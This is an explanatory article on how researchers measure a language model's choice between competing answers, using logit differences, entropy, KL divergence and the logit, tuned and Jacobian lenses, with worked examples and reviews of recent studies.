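# Logit-lens and entropy measures of how a language model decides between competing answers

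## What logits, next-token entropy and the logit lens measure

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Often more than one continuation is plausible. A document in the prompt may give one date for a battle while the model's training data gave another, or a question may involve a conflict between the duty to tell the truth and the duty to protect someone. Researchers who study how models decide between competing answers rely heavily on two measurements. The logit lens converts the network's intermediate states into scores for possible next words, and entropy is a single number that measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Both depend on the last few steps of the network's computation.

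### From a prompt to a probability distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers, according to *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist that introduced the logit lens.

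From there on the network works by addition. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling inside the layer:

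hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + MLPₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. If we unroll the formula, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the updates from all the layers.

The prediction comes from the final vector at the last position of the prompt. Final normalisation rescales that vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then multiplies it and yields one number per token. That number is the token's logit, its score before the scores become probabilities. A function called softmax does the conversion:

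p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. The software running the model takes the most probable token or draws one at random, appends it to the text and repeats the whole process.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit of 14 can't be interpreted without knowing the others. Dividing every logit by a positive number, called the temperature, flattens or sharpens the distribution without changing the order of the tokens. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series, explicitly includes the temperature in its entropy calculation, which is good practice because entropies computed at different temperatures are not comparable.

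### Four measures of a contest between answers

Suppose two incompatible answers are each represented by one token, A and B. The logit difference, z(A) − z(B), is the simplest measure, and the right one for determining which answer leads and by how much. It is positive when A leads and negative when B leads. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same sum, so the difference equals the natural logarithm of p(A)/p(B) and doesn't depend on the logits of other tokens.

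Next-token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

again with the sum over the full vocabulary. It comes out in bits. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and for GPT-2 it could reach at most 15.6 bits, when all 50,257 tokens are equally likely. The question here is how concentrated the prediction is, whatever the prediction may be. A convenient translation, which *Lapras* uses, is to ask how many equally likely tokens would have the same entropy. For an entropy of H bits the number is 2 to the power H.

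Decision entropy is best understood as the same formula applied only to the competing answers, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. It measures how evenly probability is spread across those answers. Its maximum is log₂ k bits for k answers, or 1 bit for two. With two answers, it adds no information to the logit difference because it depends only on the size of that difference, not its sign. It becomes useful when there are three or more answers.

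The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) compares two whole distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log₂ (P(v)/Q(v))

Researchers use KL divergence to measure how much a distribution has changed, for instance between an intermediate layer and the last one, or between a normal run and a run with an intervention. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, so it is not a distance. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist plotted the divergence of each layer from the final output and described a jump away from the input followed by a smooth approach to the output. An addendum withdraws that description as misleading, after a reader pointed out that the divergences do not measure distances along a path.

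### A worked example

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and answer B a probability of 0.30, with so little left for other tokens that we can ignore it. The first row of the table shows this starting distribution, P. The other rows show three ways an intervention or a change of prompt might alter it, and the last column gives the KL divergence D(P‖Q), where Q is the distribution in that row.

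| State | p(A) | p(B) | All other tokens | Logit difference | Next-token entropy (bits) | Decision entropy (bits) | KL divergence from start (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Sharpened | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | +2.94 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Diluted | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50, spread evenly over 1,000 tokens | +0.85 | 6.42 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

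Swapping the two probabilities changes the answer but leaves both entropies the same, so someone who recorded only entropy would miss the change. In *TriLens*, a method for detecting false answers from entropies inside the model, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) list as an advantage that entropy does not depend on which tokens are involved. That may well be an advantage for their purpose, but it is a limitation when studying competing answers.

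In the sharpened case, entropy falls by two thirds and the answer stays the same. The model has become more confident in A, but A was already the most likely answer, so the drop in entropy doesn't by itself show that a conflict was resolved.

In the diluted case, which is easy to misread, half of the probability moves to a thousand tokens unrelated to the question, such as line breaks, stray punctuation and openings like "Well" or "The". Next-token entropy rises from 0.88 to 6.42 bits, or from about 2 equally likely tokens to about 86. But the logit difference between A and B does not change, and neither does decision entropy. The rise reflects a change in the format or fluency of the output, not in how the model decides between A and B.

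KL divergence also fails to distinguish these cases. Reversing the answer and merely sharpening it give nearly the same value (0.49 and 0.47 bits), and the dilution gives the largest value even though it leaves the balance between the competing answers unchanged. KL divergence also depends on direction. Going from the sharpened distribution to the starting one gives 0.29 bits, compared with 0.47 in the opposite direction.

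The diluted case is also harder to measure through a company's interface. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable tokens at the time of writing, and estimates that entropies computed from such lists are slightly too low. The error is small when the 20 tokens cover nearly all of the probability. In the diluted case they would cover barely half, and the computed entropy would be about 1 bit instead of the true 6.42.

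### Decision entropy has no agreed definition

Papers on entropy in language models often use the word "decision", but they mean different things by it. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) defines a decision as the selection of the next token, so the entropy of a decision is the entropy over the full vocabulary. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "decision points" only for positions in a generated text where the full-vocabulary entropy exceeds a threshold. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) uses "decision strategies" for patterns in how entropy changes between layers, and interprets a rise as widening the set of candidate tokens and a fall as pruning it.

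*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) comes close to the narrower sense. The experiment asks two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, to state a stance in a structured format, and records the probabilities of seven stance labels at the position directly after the "stance" field opens. It then computes the entropy over those seven and divides by log₂ 7, so that the result should lie between 0 and 1. The result of a calculation like this depends on whether the probabilities are first rescaled to sum to 1. In the diluted case, the entropy sum is 0.94 bits with the raw probabilities of 0.35 and 0.15, and 0.88 bits after rescaling them to 0.70 and 0.30. The gap is small here, but its size depends on how much probability has gone to other tokens, which the narrower measure is meant to exclude.

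*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) separates the two quantities most clearly. Vera takes a model's internal state at the last position of the prompt, just before the first output token, and calls the next-token entropy at that point "intention entropy". Vera notes that the name does not imply that models have conscious intentions. The study covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, and three question sets: GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems with free-form answers, and the multiple-choice sets ARC-Challenge and AQUA-RAT. For each combination of model and question set, Vera ran 200 questions under three kinds of prompt. One asked for a direct answer, one asked for step-by-step thinking, and a control asked for long text unrelated to solving the problem.

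Step-by-step prompting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 47.3%. All three models improved on GSM8K but got worse on ARC-Challenge. Entropy fell in Mistral and rose in Llama even though both improved at mathematics, which suggests that entropy does not measure doubt about the answer.

Vera's more mundane explanation is convincing. The entropy is computed over the whole vocabulary at the first output position, so it changes with the wording at the end of the prompt, including suffixes and separators. After an instruction to reason step by step, the first token is likely to start a preamble, and the entropy then reflects the choice of how to begin a sentence. Vera therefore treats it as a measure of "local generative dispersion", not as calibrated uncertainty about the options. The entropy also only weakly predicted which individual questions a model would get right.

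For multiple-choice questions, the paper proposes two better measures: entropy normalised over the option letters, which is decision entropy in the sense above, and the logit margin between the leading options. It reports neither because the saved files contained the total entropy for each question but not the option probabilities, which can't be recovered from the total. The study explains the distinction between total and decision entropy very well but gives no evidence of how much the two differ in practice. Anyone repeating it would need to save the option scores during the run.

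### A token is not a concept

Most real answers can be expressed by more than one token, although the discussion so far has assumed one token per answer. "Yes", "yes" and "yeah" express the same answer, but a tokenizer usually gives them separate entries. If a model assigns 0.25 to "Yes", 0.20 to "yes", 0.30 to "No" and the rest to other tokens, the most probable token is "No", even though the affirmative answer has a total probability of at least 0.45. At a single position, this can be fixed by representing each answer as a set of tokens and adding up their probabilities before comparing answers. Without that step, next-token entropy counts uncertainty between two spellings as uncertainty between two answers.

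No list of tokens covers every paraphrase, however. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, handles synonyms directly. Vera describes the method as sampling several complete outputs, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. This requires many runs of the model, and because it applies to finished answers, it can't show what happens between one layer and the next.

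Tokens can also be hard to interpret when the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, because a piece may not name a concept by itself. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 is given "an aut" and has to supply the rest of "autoregressive". An intermediate layer predicts "oreceptor", which would complete "autoreceptor", before later layers predict "oregressive". Barez and colleagues make the same point with "photoperiodism". A high score for the fragment "photo" could belong to that word or to many others.

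Researchers commonly use the first token of an answer to represent the whole answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompts that forbid a model to use a particular word, does this for its longer target words, and *Confident but Conflicted* does it for its stance labels. The method works as long as the competing answers begin with different tokens. If the options were "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", both would begin with the same token, and the model would choose between them at a later position that had not been measured. *Certain but not Probable?* notes that the full solution is to use the distribution over all possible output sequences, which is seldom practical to compute.

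### The logit lens

All four measures can be taken at the model's output. The logit lens extends them to the layers before it. It takes the residual stream after layer ℓ and applies the steps that normally come only at the end:

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

where U is the unembedding and norm the final normalisation. The result is a next-token distribution for each layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. From it one can compute an entropy, a logit difference or a KL divergence layer by layer. One can also find the decision depth: the earliest layer from which the model's final top answer ranks first and stays there.

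Versions of the formula differ slightly. Yang and colleagues and *Semantic Gravity Wells* include the final normalisation, Barez and colleagues leave it out of their definition, and nostalgebraist's plots used the normalised vectors without the learned adjustment that follows. *Semantic Gravity Wells* also confirms for every prompt that the lens exactly reproduces the model's real output at the last layer, as it should. Other studies could easily copy this check.

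When nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the early layers gave nonsense or rough guesses of the right grammatical kind. Later layers gave better guesses, and their distributions often came close to the final one long before the last layer. After "model with 175", one intermediate guess was "million". The final output was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion".

Training does not require the vector at layer 12 to be in a form that the unembedding can decode, so the logit lens is not guaranteed to work. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why it often does. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from layer to layer. Transformer training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours many small changes over one large one. The post also describes a model that would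 defeat the method by performing exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotating its vectors by an arbitrary amount at each layer. The vectors would keep all their information and the outputs would be identical, but the lens would produce gibberish. The lens therefore depends on intermediate layers using the same coordinates as the final layer. A model's behaviour does not determine whether they do, and in some real models the earlier layers match poorly.

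In a 28-layer model, *Semantic Gravity Wells* traces the probability of the forbidden word and finds it near zero from layer 0 to layer 21. Between layers 22 and 27, the runs separate. When the model obeys the instruction, the word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then drops. When it disobeys, the probability keeps climbing, reaching 0.86 in the cases where the prompt most strongly favours the word. The late separation shows what the unembedding can read at each depth. The low early values do not establish the paper's further claim that the model has not yet decided in those layers.

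A word that the logit lens ranks low at one position may still be recorded at another, from which the network can copy it. In one test in *interpreting GPT*, the text mentioned one thing that people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then began a second sentence in the same way. GPT-2 correctly predicted that "plasma" would come again. At the position of that prediction, the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers, but at the first "plasma" the word remained clearly visible from layer to layer.

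Entropy curves across layers also need careful interpretation, because entropy alone doesn't show whether probability is split between competing answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of contradictory facts within a model's own memory, computes lens entropy and KL divergence from the final layer in "clean" and "mix" versions of GPT2-XL. The two entropies fall together until layer 40, after which the clean model's continues towards 0 and the mix model's rises towards 1. The paper interprets the rise as probability shifting onto competing candidates, which may be correct. But if entropy is measured in bits, a value of about 1 could come from two equally likely answers, or from one answer with probability 0.935 and the rest spread evenly over a thousand irrelevant tokens. The logit difference between the two contradictory facts would distinguish these cases.

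### Reading and intervening

Even a careful lens reading is correlational. It shows only that a token can be extracted from a vector with the unembedding matrix, not whether later layers use that information. Barez and colleagues distinguish "information recoverable from the activation" from information that the model uses in its computation.

Direct logit attribution gives a finer-grained reading by measuring how much each attention module or MLP contributed to the logit difference between A and B. The final vector is a sum, so one can multiply each term by the unembedding separately. For a given prompt, final normalisation amounts to dividing every contribution by the same number, so the shares still add up. The method counts only direct contributions. If an early component adds information that a later MLP uses to produce the answer, the method attributes that effect to the later MLP.

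Yang and colleagues similarly apply the logit lens to the output of each attention module and each MLP. They normalise each output separately, so the readings do not add up to the whole, and they describe the results as preferences of an isolated component rather than predictions. A classifier trained on the entropies of these readings and of the residual stream scored higher than all six earlier detectors of false answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This shows that the entropies correlate with error, but not whether they help cause it.

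To learn what a component does, researchers change it and watch the output. Three interventions recur:

- **Steering** adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector usually represents some behaviour or idea that the experimenter wants to promote. A fair test compares it with a random vector of the same length, because any large enough push may disturb the output.
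- **Ablation** removes a component's contribution, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it. If nothing changes, the component may still have been in use, since another part of the network can sometimes do the same work.
- **Activation patching** takes an activation from a run on one prompt and inserts it at the matching place in a run on another. Suppose that the logit difference is +2 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, and that inserting one activation from the first run moves the second to +0.5. The patch has then recovered half of the gap.

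A readout can predict a model's choices without providing a reliable way to change them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout from up to 12 tokens of a model's reasoning predicted how concentrated its choice of action would be, with a rank correlation of 0.771 on new cases. A baseline that used only length reached 0.644, so length may explain part of the readout's success. The experimenters then added a direction associated with a particular action to the same stretch of reasoning. The model switched to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, and a random direction of equal size was just as effective.

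Replacing the entire 12-token state with one from another run had more effect. The action changed in 25.0% of pairs, and in 20.8% it changed to the action of the run that supplied the state. Something in that state therefore influences the choice, even though steering along the chosen direction worked no better than noise. The steering result is limited, since the tests covered only certain layers and directions. There was also no positive control to show that the procedure could have succeeded, because no steering direction was known to work in this model.

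Even when an intervention succeeds, the logit difference between two answers at the first output token can be the wrong way to measure its effect. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K problems and compares the first output token with and without the added vector. Without steering, the most probable tokens are direct answers or the beginnings of them, such as "$", "16" and "12". With steering, probability moves to tokens that open a worked solution, a change that favours neither 16 nor 12. The numerical answer now comes many tokens later, so a logit difference at the first position would compare two tokens that are both unlikely to come next.

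## One prompt read with the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Decision depth depends on the lens as well as the model. Researchers use three main lenses to turn an intermediate layer into scores over tokens, and the same answer to the same prompt can appear at very different depths under each.

### GPT-2 in 2020

In the GPT-2 readouts in *interpreting GPT*, good guesses about the next token often appeared well before the last layer, while the input token almost never appeared. Nostalgebraist speculated that GPT-2 immediately converts each token into guesses about the next one, then uses the remaining layers to refine them.

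Some results in the post don't fit this account. The earliest layers sometimes gave irrelevant words such as "Garland". When a text repeated itself many times, the lens showed the pattern only in the upper half of the network. The lower half may not have detected the repetition, or may have stored it in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Nostalgebraist allowed for the second possibility. He explained the name "lens" as a reminder that the method is one way of extracting information, and added that the activations probably hold other information that token scores can't show.

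*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. A token's ranking first at an early layer therefore doesn't prove that the model has decided.

### Why the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, gave GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, a passage from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, so someone using it alone would have dated every prediction to that layer or later. Their own method, the tuned lens, produced plausible predictions in earlier layers from the same activations.

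The logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models. This is the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2, so the same readout can mean different things in different models.

One cause is representational drift, in which different layers may encode the same feature along different directions. Belrose and colleagues measured it with covariance matrices, which show how the components of the residual stream vary together across many tokens. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, the matrices of two layers differ more the further apart the layers are. Part of the change is abrupt because layer 4 introduces two components with very large variance, but the drift is smooth when those two are excluded.

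Another cause is that the logit lens skips the remaining layers, as if they added nothing. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the final layer may rely on it, but an intermediate vector doesn't yet include it.

As a result, the lens favours some tokens regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's average output probabilities. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes. If the lens favours token A over token B at layer 10 on every prompt, a positive logit difference at that layer is not evidence that the model prefers A on a particular prompt. A simple control is to run matched prompts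 on which B should win and check whether A still leads at that layer.

### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer before the usual final steps:

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The matrix Aₗ converts the residual stream to the final layer's coordinates, and the constant vector bₗ approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts Aₗ and bₗ, starting from the plain logit lens, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and report that training a full set of lenses takes under an hour on eight GPUs.

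The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, not the correct next word, so training doesn't reward it for supplying facts that the model lacks. However, the lens can reduce its training error by guessing the final output from anything in the vector that correlates with that output.

The correction makes a difference even in GPT-2, where the logit lens works comparatively well. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of the last layer of GPT-2 small, measured how often each lens ranked the correct next token first over 204,800 tokens of text. These are some of its figures:

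| Point in the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Accuracy first passes 10% at layer 6 with the logit lens and at layer 2 with the tuned lens.

The choice of lens can even reverse conclusions about which questions take the most layers to decide. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to compute the decision depth of individual questions in Pythia 12B. They compared it with how late in training the model's answer to each question stopped changing, expecting that questions learned later would also need more layers. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs, some of which are paraphrases, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation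 on 8 of 11 tasks, but on RTE, one of the other three, it reached only 0.156, against 0.347 for the logit lens.

### Whether a trained lens can run ahead of the model

A trained readout can rely on features that the model itself doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for this. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model while it ran. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model's output.

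They also replaced the part of the vector along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text, and checked whether the lens's readout and the model's output changed in similar ways. At every layer of Pythia 160M, the two changes matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests show that the lens relies on features the model also uses, but not that the model has already computed the answer the lens displays. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. An early direction representing France would push the tuned lens towards "Paris", because such vectors usually led to "Paris" in its training. The same direction would also affect the model's final output, so the lens would pass both tests even if no layer had retrieved the capital yet.

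*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the tuned lens reveals factual information emerging much earlier than the logit lens suggests. The tuned lens's closer match with the final output isn't enough to establish this.

There is direct evidence that part of the early advantage comes from the lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In roughly the first third of the layers, removing bₗ, a constant that is the same for every prompt, made the tuned lens's readouts almost identical to those of the logit lens. Nearly all of the improvement at those depths therefore came from that constant.

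A constant can improve accuracy by favouring common words. In the first row of the table, the vector contains nothing about the earlier text, yet the tuned lens is still right 3.5% of the time. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia, so always guessing the most common one would be right more than 2% of the time.

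Gupta and colleagues nevertheless interpret such readouts as the model's own guesses. With a tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top tokens at the first layer came from those ten, compared with 33% of the final predictions, and later layers changed almost 80% of these early choices. They conclude that the early layers rely on word frequencies because they have gathered little context. Gurnee and colleagues' result suggests instead that the lens itself introduces the frequencies. Gupta and colleagues report that ablations of the lens support their view, and the two groups studied different models, so the question remains open. When comparing two specific answers, it is safer to disregard tuned-lens readings from the first few layers.

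### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a third method in July 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which involves no training to match the model's output. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry gives the change in one component of the final vector per small change in one component of the vector at layer ℓ. The researchers compute this table for the final vector at the same token position and at every later position. They then average over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix Jₗ per layer:

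pₗ = softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers usually stop the calculation one layer before the end because the last layer sometimes adds noise.

Because it uses an average, the Jacobian lens targets words that the model could report, not its next token. A word scores highly if the vector makes it more likely at any later point, even far beyond the next token. Averaging over many passages keeps a general tendency to say the word and largely cancels effects that occur in only one context.

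*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on a prompt that asks the model to think of a sport without naming it. The model writes about a boot striking a sphere. At layer 42, the J-lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens, applied to the same vector, returns fragments of punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already shows the right word, but with low probability, and the J-lens concentrates the probability on it.

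Entropy also depends on the lens. If no token has a probability above about 0.001, the entropy is at least 10 bits, which would suggest that the layer has no clear candidate, even though the J-lens puts over half the probability on a single word there.

### Three readings of one prompt

The three methods disagree most clearly on a two-step prompt that Gurnee and colleagues gave to Sonnet 4.5. The answer is "red", and the unstated intermediate step is "Mars". On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the tuned lens shows "red" from 38 onward. The logit lens shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58, then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". A study that measured decision depth with only the tuned lens would put the answer at 38, before either of the other lenses shows it.

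Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens shows "red" early because it skips ahead to the output. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains that a method fitted to the final layer learns what usually follows from the present state, including the results of later computation. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger that later computation, so its readout stays closer to what the vector currently contains.

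The same pattern appears across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found the intermediate step most reliably on every set, and the logit lens usually came second. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two sets where the next token was just a full stop or a line break.

Interventions also support the J-lens. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one intermediate with another by swapping the vector's components along their two J-lens directions. In all three model sizes tested, the final answer changed to match the new intermediate more often than with the other lenses. The review also notes that, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate changed the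 output more than swapping the answer. If the model had already computed the answer in those layers, one would expect swapping the answer to have the larger effect.

Barez and colleagues note that the J-lens covers only concepts with a single token and that its early-layer readouts are noisy. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any actual prompt. In their analysis, the lens amplifies a direction according to the product of the size of its effect, its steadiness across later positions and its consistency across contexts.

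Consistency across contexts could be a problem for research on competing answers. Ostrow and colleagues mention the rule "today is opposite day", which would change how a model must process everything after it. An instruction to trust a document over memory may work similarly. If so, the J-lens could show both candidate answers clearly and still miss the feature that determines which one the model gives.

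### The attempted replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner independently tried to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2, using 60 new prompts and recording where each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the token was in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other.

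The experimenter checked that the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when Jₗ was the identity, and that the computed sensitivities matched those of the real network. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but refitting on 150 changed little. Gurnee and colleagues had found that 10 prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses on Sonnet 4.5, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor ranks here. The fitting recipe matters more. Leaving out the first 32 token positions lowered the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, which is still far behind the logit lens.

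However, the main test measures next-token prediction, which is not what the J-lens is meant to do, so a lens that correctly shows "Mars" is marked wrong when the next token is "red". Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and called this "a feature rather than a defect".

A second test on GPT-2 gives stronger evidence against the J-lens. It scored predictions of the tokens one to five positions ahead, where averaging over later positions ought to help. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) at every distance. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats at one position ahead to about 7 at five. The test is still indirect, because the words that a vector tends to promote across many contexts need not be the words that appear next in a particular text. A direct test would use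 questions with a known intermediate step, check whether the lens finds that step, and then swap it for another to see if the answer changes. GPT-2 would have to answer these questions without writing out the steps, and there may not be many that it can.

The replication also shows that word frequency can distort a rank. Both lenses share a final constant that favours common tokens. Subtracting it moved the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, which means much of its apparent success there came from ranking frequent words highly. The J-lens's median rank went from 2,759 to 40,992, close to the bottom of the vocabulary.

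Results on larger models are more favourable but mixed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* tested the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. It reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and prompts with typing errors, but not those for poetry or arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, the reverse of the pattern in Claude. The review suggests that the questions may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that lie close together in the model's representations. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of suppressed answers in Minerva-7B, found only a small advantage for the J-lens, which detected 25 suppressed answers between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, compared with 21 for the logit lens.

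The J-lens is therefore not a straightforward replacement for the logit lens in tracking which of two final answers leads, especially in small models. It is more useful for seeing what the model computes before it reaches the answer.

### Requirements for comparing layers

A study should repeat the reading with at least one other lens before claiming that one answer overtakes another at a particular layer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open models can explain closed ones, reran its logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts. The choice of lens did not significantly change the results, although the check used one random seed and only some of the layers. When the lenses disagree, a study should report the range of layers instead of choosing the earliest. If the tuned lens shows an answer well before the other lenses do, the answer may be predictable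 at that depth before the model has computed it.

Even when the lenses agree, the causal question remains open, because they all decode vectors through the same unembedding. Activation patching is a check that doesn't require a lens, and Gupta and colleagues used it to test a layer boundary they had found with the tuned lens. For competing answers, one can patch activations from a run in which A wins into a run in which B wins, one layer at a time, and see which layer's patch switches the output to A.

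Even a successful patch can be hard to interpret, because it transfers everything in the vector. A patch from the Mars prompt could make another run answer "red" by carrying over "red", or by carrying over "Mars", from which later layers compute the colour. Swapping the two separately helps to distinguish these cases. If, at a given layer, replacing "Mars" changes the colour in the answer and replacing "red" has no effect, the model is probably still computing the answer there, even if the tuned lens already shows "red".

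## Multiple-choice questions: the layer at which the answer settles

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient way to follow competing answers through a model's layers. The prompt labels each option with a letter, and the model replies with one letter. Each letter is a single token, so researchers can compare a handful of logits at every layer. But the model has to work out which option is right and also match that option to its letter, and the letter logits alone don't separate these two tasks.

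### The Hard Decision Layer study

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) argue that each model's answers settle at one particular layer, whatever the questions are about. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model answered 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (questions that require combining several facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). Every question had four options, and the prompt ended with "The correct option is: (", so the next token should be a letter.

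At that last position, they applied the logit lens to every layer and ranked the four letters from 1 (the highest logit) to 4. For each layer, they then averaged the rank of the model's final choice over the 100 questions. The average would be 2.5 if the lens put the letters in random order, and it is 1 at the last layer by definition. The hard decision layer is where the average falls most steeply.

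The printed formula disagrees with this description:

ℓ* = argmax [r(ℓ) − r(ℓ−1)]

Here r(ℓ) is the average rank after layer ℓ. A lower number is a better rank, so the bracket is negative when the final answer's rank improves, and the formula picks the layer where it worsens the most. For Qwen on QASC, the average goes from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25, which makes the bracket −1.27. Swapping the two terms fixes the formula. The average falls at the reported layer in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, so the mistake is probably a misprint and not an error in the calculation.

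In these CommonsenseQA results, accuracy at a layer is the share of questions on which the correct letter has the highest logit of the four.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy | Average rank before | Average rank at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| Llama | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 | 1.52 |
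| Granite | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
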